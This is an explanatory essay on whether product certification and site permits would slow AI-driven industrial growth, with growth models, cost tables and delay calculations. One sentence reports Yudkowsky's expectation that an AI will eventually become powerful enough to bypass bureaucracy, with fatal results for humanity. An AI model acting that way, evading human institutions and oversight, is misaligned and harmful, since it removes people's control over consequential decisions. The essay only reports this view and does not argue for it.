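# Hardware approval delays and the speed of AI-driven industrial growth

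## The argument that approvals would slow an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which physical industry grows faster and faster because robots and artificial intelligence build more robots, factories and power plants without waiting for human labour. The idea is part of a wider debate about explosive growth, which Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Output has recently grown by around 3% a year. At 30%, it would double in a little over two and a half years. In the scenario AI 2040, a continuation of AI 2027, real GDP grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, as James Pethokoukis reports with open disbelief in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*.

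One reason people doubt estimates of rapid AI-driven industrial growth is that aircraft, reactors and large buildings need official approval before anyone may use them. Approval often takes years, and using robots to build faster does not make regulators decide faster. On this view, approval times would limit how fast industry could grow, however good the machines became.

### Three stages, and a first doubling in about a year

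*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how the process might unfold. At first, AI systems direct human workers, watching through phones and cameras and giving advice in real time. The paper estimates that this raises physical output about tenfold, as workers come closer to the best performers (2×), firms run better (3×), and people who lose desk jobs move into manual work (2×). That gain comes only once. Self-reinforcing growth begins with fully autonomous robot factories, in which machines do all physical work, including making more machines. The network of factories copies itself as a whole, so no single robot has to. Nanotechnology, machinery on an atomic scale, comes later and could multiply faster because small things are quicker to build.

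Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robot factories would double by starting from what factories produce now. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new machinery and buildings in a year, the stock of such capital can double in a year; at half that output, doubling takes two. For US manufacturing as a whole in 2022, they divide $5.4 trillion of physical capital by $2.6 trillion of value produced (they write billions, but must mean trillions), which gives about two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate slightly. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for leaving it out. Superhumanly competent management might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less. The weak point is that the calculation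 treats all output as new capital, though much of what US manufacturers make is food, medicine and cars. The ratio therefore describes what the sector could do if all of it turned to making machinery.

As a cross-check, they work out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works round the clock (three times the hours) at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year. It costs perhaps $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. They think this is too optimistic, because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and a robot population that doubles quickly needs new factories. If firms now spread a factory's cost over ten years, doubling in twelve months would multiply the factory cost included in each robot's price by ten. Doubling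 in five months would also mean building factories in weeks instead of the one to two years it takes today. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, but taking human engineers and managers out of the robot's price might halve it. That brings them back to about a year, though they put less weight on this method than on the factory figures.

Forethought labels the page a rough research note and warns that the authors are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The summary table inverts both ratios. The main text also settles on a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". A stock that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, but one that doubles every three years grows by 26%, which would fall short of the explosive threshold if the whole economy grew at that rate. For comparison,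 the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods of doubling about every two years.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate. From experience curves in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They think the analogy of fruit flies and rats suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence. It gives more weight to detailed engineering, and cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy rich in robot labour could double in weeks.

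Neither of the one-year estimates accounts for permission to build. The estimates treat construction time as a small correction, on the grounds that very ambitious factories can be built in under a year when people really try. The argument that approvals would slow an industrial explosion starts from this omission.

### What an approval is

"Approval" covers several different procedures. Product certification is official approval of a design or product before anyone may sell or use it. For an airliner, an aviation authority issues a type certificate for the design, and the maker then builds copies under a production approval. A site permit is permission to build or operate at a particular place, like the building permit a homeowner needs before adding a storey. Under self-certification, used for new cars in the United States, the maker declares that a product meets the rules and the authority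 checks afterwards. A launch or operating licence allows a particular operator to carry on an activity, such as serving alcohol, launching rockets or running a nuclear reactor.

Large installations often need more than one type of approval, and these scale differently. A maker can certify a design once and then produce thousands of copies, but each new site needs its own permit. Self-certification adds almost no delay, though the maker may face a recall later. A growth loop of robots, factories and power supply would therefore face several legal requirements, and a long wait for one need not mean a long wait for the others.

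### The objection, premise by premise

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. An industrial explosion requires the growth loop to turn about once a year or faster, and to keep turning with new designs on new sites.
2. Some of the hardware that the loop needs may not lawfully operate until an authority has approved it, and approval takes years.
3. Advanced AI speeds up design and construction far more than approval, because human officials, public hearings, physical tests and statutory waiting periods set the pace of approval.
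4. Hardware that needs no approval cannot stand in for the hardware that does.
5. Governments keep the rules in force, in every country to which the industry could move.

Therefore physical industry can grow no faster than authorities approve its essential parts, and its output does not double every year.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that there is no substitute, the assumption behind what economists call weak-link growth models, in which the scarcest essential input sets the pace. It also needs the premise about governments to hold everywhere, which is a lot to assume. Someone who doubts the premise about governments can still accept a milder conclusion, that approvals would postpone an industrial explosion or determine which country has it.

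### Who has held versions of it

Hardly anyone has made this exact argument. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, trace the general worry about regulation to three texts from 2021, by Benjamin Jones, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Garfinkel. Jones and Garfinkel were reviewing Davidson's report on explosive growth.

Jones, an economist, thought growth of 30% very unlikely, partly for political reasons. He argued that if productivity doubled every two and a half years, new equipment would keep making old equipment worthless, and people who own or fly aircraft would try to block their replacements. He expected the same of doctors, lawyers and unionised public employees. His argument concerns organised resistance rather than queues at agencies, although approval procedures do give opponents a place to object. Davidson agreed that politics could cause significant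 delays, but did not think it could prevent such growth permanently. If just one region let AI and robots automate its economy, he argued, its output would explode, and other regions would either copy it or shrink to a small share of the world economy. He added that in services that need no new infrastructure, AI could do most of the work and a qualified human could provide the legally required sign-off. That may work in law and medicine, but it does not speed up the approval of a power station.

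Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, made the argument more bluntly in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". He argued that opening the borders and building houses could double GDP, but that both are largely illegal, and he expected the law to treat houses built by AI no better. He thinks such rules will keep growth near 5% a year until some AI becomes powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy, when he expects everyone to die.

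Samuel Hammond responded to Erdil and Besiroglu in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). They had cited China's growth of 10 to 15% a year as a sign that 30% was within reach. Hammond replied that China was catching up from a low base, and compared the jump to 30% to a car's acceleration. A passenger can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. He argued that anyone who forecasts that growth will break through regulatory bottlenecks is also forecasting "massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime. His argument doesn't rule out a breakthrough, but it identifies consequences that forecasters who expect the rules to give way seldom mention.

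Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related, more recent argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and diffusion, the spread of a technology through society, which they hold is slow wherever safety is critical. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, lists regulation among the "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effect, along with the need to build products and reorganise work. In his slides *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades. Several of these limits would weaken in a fully automated factory, which has no staff to retrain and no office routines to redesign. Legal limits would not weaken in the same way, so they would have to account for more of the slowdown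 in an industrial explosion than they do in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

### Why Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation unlikely to block growth

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" (which they define as a probability of 10 to 33%) that regulation blocks explosive growth. They consider limits on large training runs (the computations that produce an AI model), bans on using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision, and intellectual property rules that would keep data from developers. They concede that such laws are easier to enforce now that AI depends on large computing facilities, and that visible failures of AI systems might scare people into passing them.

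They counter that governments would have strong reasons to abandon the restrictions, because AI that could widely replace human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude and bring overwhelming military advantage. The restrictions would have to hold for decades, possibly worldwide, while training kept getting cheaper. They cite estimates from computer vision that algorithms double in efficiency every 9 to 16 months. Their precedent is England, which tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. They conclude that AI regulation would look more like nuclear arms control, which works imperfectly, than like the regulation of nuclear energy.

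Very little of this carries over to hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu use nuclear energy as their example of effective regulation, and those rules apply directly to anyone who wants to build a reactor. Better algorithms help far less with a site permit hearing than with a training run, and nobody can run a steelworks in secret. The English smugglers got around an export ban, but they did not need a licence to open a cotton mill in the destination country.

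The argument from incentives applies at least partly to hardware, since a government that wants AI badly will also want the power plants and factories that AI needs. But Erdil and Besiroglu leave open how far incentives shorten delays. Their unanswered questions include how a technology's value affects the strength of the rules against it, and whether delays follow a power law, so that each doubling of value would change them by the same proportion. They found almost no evidence to test this at the relevant scale, because few technologies, if any, have promised to multiply output by ten.

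### Four replies

People who doubt that approvals would hold back an industrial explosion usually give one or more of these replies:

- Unregulated domains: most of the machinery in the growth loop needs no lengthy approval, so industry can expand around the parts that do.
- Waivers: governments can suspend the rules, through emergency authorizations or statutory exemptions, when they want the output badly enough.
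- State pressure: governments that face impatient voters or foreign rivals will lean on their regulators until approvals come faster.
- Offshore jurisdictions: if one country holds the work up, it will move to a country that does not, an argument that Carl Shulman has developed at length.

The replies about waivers and pressure rest on the assumption that rules give way as the stakes rise, which Erdil and Besiroglu left open. Versions of this assumption are common in informal debate. One reader commented under Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI* that excessive regulation is a problem at 2 or 3% growth but probably would not matter much at 20 or 30%. On another forum, a reader of Dourado recalled a prediction that within five years, public demand for AI-designed cures for obesity would force the FDA, the US regulator of medicines, to change rapidly. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson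 from Covid, when the stakes were plain to everyone and, in his view, the FDA still worked at a leisurely pace.

The reply about offshore jurisdictions depends on finding just one willing government that also has the land, energy and suppliers. The reply about unregulated domains depends on what the growth loop contains and which laws already cover it, and doesn't require any government to change its mind.

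## Which parts of the economy and of the growth loop need approval

A lathe, an electric motor or a factory robot can usually be sold in the United States or the European Union without an official examining it first, but the building that houses it and the power station that supplies it need permits. The reply about unregulated domains is therefore much stronger for machines than for the buildings and power stations they depend on.

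### From the mine to the power plant

Ore and common metals need no certificate, but mines and smelters need permits. In the US, a mine on federal land needs an approved plan of operations and usually an environmental review, and a smelter that would count as a major source of air pollution needs a permit before construction starts. In the EU, the Industrial Emissions Directive requires permits for smelters, and a 2024 revision extended it to metal mines and large battery factories. Regulators also check new materials themselves. A US maker must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before producing a new chemical and wait for its decision. In the EU, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it. An industrial explosion would rarely require the EPA's review of new chemicals if it used known metals, but would often require it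 if it depended on a stream of new battery chemistries.

For machine tools and motors, the EU relies mostly on self-certification. The maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to replace an older directive in January 2027, keeps this route for most machines. For some dangerous types, such as metal presses that a person loads by hand, the maker may self-certify only if it follows official European standards in full; otherwise an independent body must examine the machine. A press that only robots load isn't in this category, so automation moves some machines onto the easier route.

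The US has no general approval requirement for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mostly regulates the employer who uses a machine, through rules such as those on guards for moving parts. OSHA's closest equivalent to product certification is a rule that workplaces may use only "approved" electrical equipment (29 CFR 1910.303). Approval usually means that a private laboratory recognised by OSHA has tested and listed the product, though custom-built equipment can qualify on the maker's own test data. Because the laboratories are private businesses, they can hire more testers as demand grows.

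Industrial robots follow the same rules as other machinery, with one exception that matters for AI. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a learned model controls a robot arm's movements but a conventional light curtain stops the arm when a person comes near, the maker can still self-certify. The maker needs the outside assessment if the model itself has to recognise the person and stop the arm. It is less clear how the wording applies to a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

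ISO 10218, the main technical standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It is voluntary, but makers and courts treat it as evidence of good practice. It suits robots bolted to a floor better than humanoids, because cutting the power makes an arm safe but makes a two-legged robot fall over. A separate ISO project, 25785-1, covers robots that must balance.

Neither the US nor the EU requires a safety approval for a computer chip before sale, though the US restricts exports of advanced ones. Chip factories need permits for emissions and waste water. Solar panels and batteries in the US normally need a laboratory listing because state and local electrical codes require it. In the EU, makers self-certify panels and most aspects of batteries, but the Batteries Regulation requires outside bodies to check carbon-footprint and recycled-content figures as the rules on those figures take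 effect.

The US and EU systems differ most on trucks. US makers self-certify trucks for safety, as they do cars, but a combustion engine also needs an EPA emissions certificate before sale. In the EU, a national authority has to approve each type of vehicle. Most road-vehicle rules don't apply to trucks that never leave a mine or factory site, but their engines still have to meet emissions rules.

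| Link in the growth loop | Product certification, US | Product certification, EU | Site permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore and metals | None for known materials; EPA review of new chemicals | Registration of most substances; none for unprocessed ore | Mine, water and air permits |
| Machine tools and motors | Laboratory listing of electrical equipment | Self-certification for most types | Only for the factory |
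| Industrial and humanoid robots | Laboratory listing of electrical equipment | Self-certification; outside assessment of some machine-learning safety functions | Only for the factory |
| Chips | None | None for the bare chip | Air, water and chemical permits for the chip factory |
| Solar panels and batteries | Laboratory listing under electrical codes | Mostly self-certification | Land-use and fire permits for large installations |
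| Trucks | Self-certification for safety; EPA certificate for engines | Type approval by a national authority | None for the vehicle |
| Factory buildings | None for the building as a whole | None for the building as a whole | Building permit, often with environmental permits |
| Gas and solar power plants | Listing of some components | Self-certification of most components | Land-use permit and grid connection; air permit for gas |
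| Nuclear power plants | Review of the design by the nuclear regulator | Review by the national regulator | Construction and operating licences |

In most rows, the site permit is the slow step, and building a million robots may take hundreds of new factories. Developers may also wait years for the grid operator's connection study, which isn't a safety approval but delays them just as much.

### The industries that a self-copying economy would need

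How much these permits matter depends on the mix of industries in the growth loop. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and includes 398 industries. He adds data on how much equipment and building space each industry uses and how fast the equipment and buildings wear out. He then assumes that robots and computers do all the work, and asks how fast the system could grow if it reinvested all its output.

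On the fastest path, every industry grows at the same rate, *g*. If *x* is the list of their outputs, the sums have to balance:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *Ax* is what industries use up in making other goods, such as the steel in a truck. *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital needed for growth. Economists call the highest growth rate that satisfies the equation the von Neumann growth rate.

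If plants keep running as they do now, the estimated growth rate is 0.56 a year, compounded continuously, so output doubles in 1.2 years. If they run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops, the rate rises to 0.79 and output doubles in under 11 months. This is close to Forethought's estimate of a year or less, which used cruder methods. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that replacing a worker's mind takes about as much computing as one estimate gives for the human brain. If both costs were ten times higher, output would still double in about two years with plants running as they do now.

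In the resulting economy, construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Primary metals, fabricated metals, electronics and motor vehicles each supply 6 or 7%. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Medicines barely matter to this economy because heavy industry doesn't use them as an input. Construction is the largest of these industries and the one that needs official permission for nearly every project.

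Binder then adjusts the round-the-clock rate of 0.79 for complications. Poorer ores and a costlier energy supply lower it to 0.70. Adding average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures lowers it further to 0.59, which is still growth of about 80% a year. He counts a lag as roughly half the construction time, because a builder spends the money gradually and the last materials arrive shortly before the plant opens. In a separate test without the resource costs or any equipment lag, a structure lag of one year lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.60, and a lag of two years lowers it to 0.49, which would double output every 17 months.

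Consumption makes a larger difference. Under a standard economic model of how much people save, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy doubles in 2.2 years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gives a simpler example of an economy that reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. He expects countries and companies to reinvest more than that, because rivals who consumed less would soon outproduce them.

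These growth rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's US economy, with household consumption held at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because the country now makes so little of them. Utilities, Binder's proxy for the size of the whole economy, grow slowest of the key sectors because power generation is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand. With half of output saved and a half-year lag, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Even with a low savings rate and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes less than seven years. Utilities, which hold back the transition in Binder's model, also face long waits for permits and grid connections.

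Binder says little about those waits. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he reworks production methods for an economy with cheap labour and arrives at doubling times of four to eight months. Its AI scenario removes "all regulatory and administrative time" by assumption and cuts construction to the fastest pace that anyone has demonstrated. He does take product certification into account once. When he estimates how far engineers could replace durable equipment with cheaper, short-lived versions, he leaves aircraft almost unchanged because they need certification by the Federal Aviation Administration. (Those estimates came from the AI model Claude, as he discloses, with no measurements behind them.)

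Part of the speed-up in that analysis comes from reviving older methods. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would suit an economy where robots are cheap. But it was built before the Clean Air Act of 1970, and a copy would have trouble getting an air permit today.

Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, advertises annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The closest support for this in the first three parts is the two-year lag for structures, which gives a 17-month doubling time. That lag could represent a slow permit office that eventually approved as many projects as builders proposed, but not one that approved only a fixed number a year.

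### How fast robot production could scale

Binder's model requires tens of millions of robots within a few years. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine whether manufacturers could supply them. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because the base is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots was about 81,000 and doubled every ten months. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 and doubled every eight years.

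Past emergencies suggest how much a surge in demand could speed up production. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, though building the industry still took four years. In the cases judged most comparable, the annual growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for robots would mean doubling times of five to eight months for four-legged ones and 10 to 16 months for mature types.

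Construction time and the supply of precision reducers stand out as physical limits on making humanoid robots. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when money is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Precision reducers are the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If all the suitable reducers now made went into humanoids, they would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

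If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would need unusually good luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimates assume human managers and workers and mostly leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

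Denain and Rivière do not include product approval among the constraints they analyse, which fits the table above. Site permits may account for part of the gap between Chinese and Western construction times, but the analysis does not split those times into waiting and building. Twenty very large plants are few enough for governments to give each one special treatment, but the mines, smelters and power stations that supply them would be far more numerous.

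### The share of output and investment that needs certification

Official statistics don't group industries by the kind of approval their products need, so any estimate has to assign industries one at a time. The table below does this for the United States, using rounded figures for about 2023, when GDP was around $28 trillion. The estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, which is enough to distinguish 2% from 20%. Value added, an industry's contribution to GDP, is its output minus its purchases from other industries. Physical investment covers structures, equipment and housing. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts it at about 13% of GDP, or $3.6 trillion.

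| Products that need certification | Value added, $ billion | Physical investment, $ billion | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and parts | 130 | 40 | Includes military aircraft, which need no civil type certificate |
| Medicines | 190 | 0 | Patients use them up, so they do not count as investment |
| Medical devices | 70 | 110 | Many low-risk devices need no prior approval |
| Nuclear power | 35 | 10 | Nearly all of it comes from reactors licensed decades ago |
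| Total | 425 | 160 | |
| Share of the US total | 1.5% | 4.4% | |

(Investment in medical devices exceeds value added because hospitals also buy imports, and because the price of a device includes parts from other industries.)

Structures and housing account for roughly $2 trillion of the $3.6 trillion of physical investment, or about 55%, and most of them need a site permit but no product certification. Ordinary equipment, which needs neither this kind of product certificate nor its own site permit, accounts for about 40%. More than half of the $2 trillion is housing, which robots do not need. Without housing, structures fall to a little over a third of physical investment and certified products rise to about 6%.

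The most debatable choice is to leave out cars and trucks. Their engines need an EPA certificate in the US, and the EU requires approval of the whole vehicle. Counting business purchases of vehicles would raise the certified share of investment to around 11%. Another debatable choice is to count only the makers of certified products and ignore the industries that cannot work without those products. Hospitals, clinics and airlines produce another 7 or 8% of GDP. Including them brings the share of the economy that depends on certified products close to 10%, though hospitals would continue much of their work with equipment they already own.

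### How a small share can cap the total

A sector that produces 10% of output could still limit the other 90%. Suppose total output *Y* depends on a frozen sector *F* and the rest of the economy *R*, both measured relative to their present size:

*Y* = [*f F*^ρ + (1 − *f*) *R*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *f* is the frozen sector's share of spending today, and ρ (rho) describes how well one kind of output can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, like engines and wheels, and an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If *F* stays at 1 while *R* grows without limit, a negative ρ makes *R*^ρ shrink to zero, and output approaches *f*^(1/ρ). With *f* = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the limit is ten times today's output.

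Growth slows long before output reaches the ceiling. In this example, when the rest of the economy has doubled, total output is 1.8 times its starting level. After two doublings it is 3.1 times, and after three, 4.7 times. By then the frozen sector takes almost half of all spending, because everyone is bidding for the one thing that is still scarce.

The result depends heavily on ρ. Economists usually express it through the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1. With an elasticity of 0.3, the parts are harder to substitute for one another, ρ is about −2.3, and the ceilings are much lower.

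| Frozen share of spending | Maximum rise in output, σ = 0.5 | Maximum rise in output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 67-fold | 6-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2-fold |

A tenfold rise is a little over three doublings, so even this ceiling would allow a few years of explosive growth. A 2.7-fold rise is fewer than two doublings.

The lower elasticity comes from the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. (Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.) In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive an equivalent formula for the opposite case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and the rest stay as they are. If AI became infinitely productive at a third of the economy, roughly all the cognitive work it might take over, GDP would rise by only 18%, because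 the unchanged tasks would limit output.

Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of US business productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. At an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57%. Most of the gains therefore came from moving machines into new tasks. An important weakness in the data is that the record of which tasks were automated, and when, comes from asking ChatGPT. The economists themselves call this measurement "heroic" and label the paper preliminary.

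Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth at two speeds of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, output would rise about 3.6-fold at the elasticity used in the simulations. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

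*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not be rapid until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to this idea. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and that the slow growth he predicts comes almost entirely from the low elasticity of substitution between tasks rather than from the pace of automation. If so, the forecast depends mainly on an elasticity estimated from past economies, none of which had machines that could do most human work.

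### Whether the loop needs the frozen products

Binder replies more directly that most weak links lie outside the growth loop. Whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to how fast robots can build factories. Medicines, most medical devices and airliners, which make up most of the certified output in the estimate above, are also outside the loop. People would miss new medicines, but their absence wouldn't slow steel production.

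This reply changes what is being measured. Binder forecasts physical output and avoids converting it into GDP, whereas Jones and Tonetti model GDP. Both could be right. The number of factories and robots might double every year while GDP rose much more slowly, because machinery had become cheap and people spent most of their income on whatever was still scarce. That would be an industrial explosion without meeting the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and its military and political effects would depend more on the factories than on GDP.

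Binder also considers tasks inside the loop that AI cannot do. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument doesn't apply to approvals, because redundant welders cannot issue a reactor licence unless a government hires and trains them to do so.

The need to certify a product inside the growth loop matters less if something uncertified can do the same job. Electricity is essential, for example, but it doesn't have to come from reactors. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a fully electric economy grows at 0.50 a year on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, so avoiding nuclear licensing would lengthen the doubling time by less than two months. This comparison is too favorable to solar, because four hours of storage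 won't run a factory through a winter night and the model leaves out backup and extra transmission lines. But even if the gap were much larger, the ban on unlicensed reactors would slow growth without stopping it.

The formula also assumes that the *quantity* of the frozen product cannot grow, but product certification rarely prevents that. If a regulator stopped approving new aircraft designs, aviation technology would stay at today's level, but manufacturers could keep building the approved designs. Binder's one-year doubling assumes no new technology beyond automation, so a freeze on new designs would not slow growth in his basic scenario. It would slow growth in scenarios where better machines accelerate it.

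Site permits can limit how much gets built, and construction is the largest industry in Binder's loop. His model allows no substitute for it because each industry uses inputs in fixed proportions. This means an elasticity of substitution of zero, which is stricter than anything Jones and Tonetti assume. If permit offices held construction to its present volume, the loop could still add the same amount of floor space every year, but each addition would be a smaller percentage of the total. Engineers could work around the limit for a while by fitting more machines into existing buildings or putting them outdoors. After that, the growth rate would depend on how many permits the offices could issue and how long each one took.

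## What a delay does to a growth rate

A five-year wait for approval could cut an automated industry's growth rate by almost three-quarters or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on whether the wait applies to every machine, only to the first copy of a new design, or to each generation of machines before engineers can start on the next. If a regulator can decide only a limited number of applications a year, the wait also gets longer as industry grows. The four cases here use round numbers and are illustrations, not forecasts.

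### Every new machine waits

Take an industry of robots that build robots. Each year its working machines produce *b* times their own value in new machines, and the industry reinvests everything, but no machine may start work until *T* years after it leaves the factory. The machines at work today are therefore the ones that existed *T* years ago. If the stock grows at a steady continuous rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−*gT*), which gives

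*g* = *b* e^(−*gT*)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster the stock grows, the larger the share of it that is new and still idle. The equation has no tidy solution, but trial and error finds *g* quickly. Economists call these time-to-build models. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) sets out a version, following Bambi (2008), in which output depends on the capital that existed a fixed "gestation period" earlier. Unlike the simple equation, that version also deducts consumption and wear.

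| Wait before use | Doubling time, *b* = 0.5 | Doubling time, *b* = 1 | Doubling time, *b* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 3 weeks |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 3 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 9.5 months |
| 5 years | 3.6 years | 2.6 years | 14 months |

The middle column's growth rate before any delay is a little higher than the 0.79 a year that Binder estimates for round-the-clock production in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. With a five-year wait for every machine, this industry still doubles every 2.6 years. It grows by about 30% a year, right at the threshold for explosive growth. If it reinvested only half its output, it would match the *b* = 0.5 column and grow by 21% a year, which is below the threshold.

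Growth in the first few years would be slower than the steady rate. If a five-year rule took effect today and exempted only the machines already at work, no new machine would start work for five years, so the working stock would not grow. With *b* = 1, it would then grow to six times its size over the next five years.

A five-year wait slows fast loops proportionally more than slow ones. It makes the doubling time 3.8 times as long when *b* = 1, but 20 times as long when *b* = 12, because 95% of all the machines are then standing idle. A loop that could otherwise double every week would need almost 11 months. The wait also reduces the benefit of better machinery, so machines that reproduce their value 12 times as fast raise the growth rate only 2.3-fold. Such a delay would therefore leave industry growing quickly but remove most of the later acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar expect.

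Erdil and Besiroglu model a different kind of delay and find a smaller effect. In their model, new investment comes into use gradually, some of it almost at once and some much later. When the average lag equals the time that capital takes to reproduce its own value, the growth rate falls to 62% of what it would have been without the lag. A fixed wait of the same length reduces it to 57%. They conclude that they can ignore investment delays because other uncertainties in their estimates are much larger. That is reasonable for lags of a year or two in the economy they model, where capital produces about two-thirds of its own value a year before consumption, but much less so when capital reproduces itself quickly and approval takes a long time.

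Growth also depends on how much waiting times vary. With *b* = 12 and waits that vary but average five years, their formula gives a doubling time of under six months, compared with 14 months when every machine waits exactly five years. In their model, nearly a fifth of new machines enter service within a year, and those machines account for most of the compounding. A regulator that approves some applications in weeks and others in a decade may therefore slow growth much less than one that makes everyone wait the average time.

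Most of the growth loop's machinery needs no certificate, so a realistic delay would apply to only part of it. Binder's method for construction lags, which charges each kind of capital for the growth it forgoes while idle, can handle this too. If a share *p* of new capital has to wait and the builder times the rest to arrive when it is ready, the equation becomes

*b* = *g* [(1 − *p*) + *p* e^(*gT*)]

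Certified products make up about 6% of US physical investment outside housing. If that 6% were delayed by five years and *b* = 1, the doubling time would rise from 0.7 to 1.3 years. If the same delay applied to a third of new capital, which is roughly the share of that investment that goes to structures, the doubling time would rise to 1.9 years. Delaying a small share of capital therefore slows growth more than its size suggests, even if every other purchase is perfectly timed.

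All of this assumes that finished capital stands idle while it waits for approval. A permit that comes before construction ties up much less capital, since the applicant has not yet bought materials or equipment. An industry that doubles every year could apply today for the factories it will want in five years, which means 32 applications for every factory it is building now. A fixed five-year wait would then not slow its growth after the first five years. But firms would have to choose sites and layouts five years ahead, which is hard when the machines inside the building change every few months. They would also need permitting offices to process 32 times the present number of applications.

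### Only the design waits

A type certificate works differently, because the maker can build as many copies as it likes once the design has passed. Suppose the best available design improves by 10% a year and approval takes five years. The machines in production are always five years behind the newest design, which is 1.6 times as good, but both improve by 10% a year. If the quality of the newest design follows e^(*at*) and approval takes time *T*, the quality of machines in production follows e^(*a*(*t* − *T*)), which grows at the same rate *a*.

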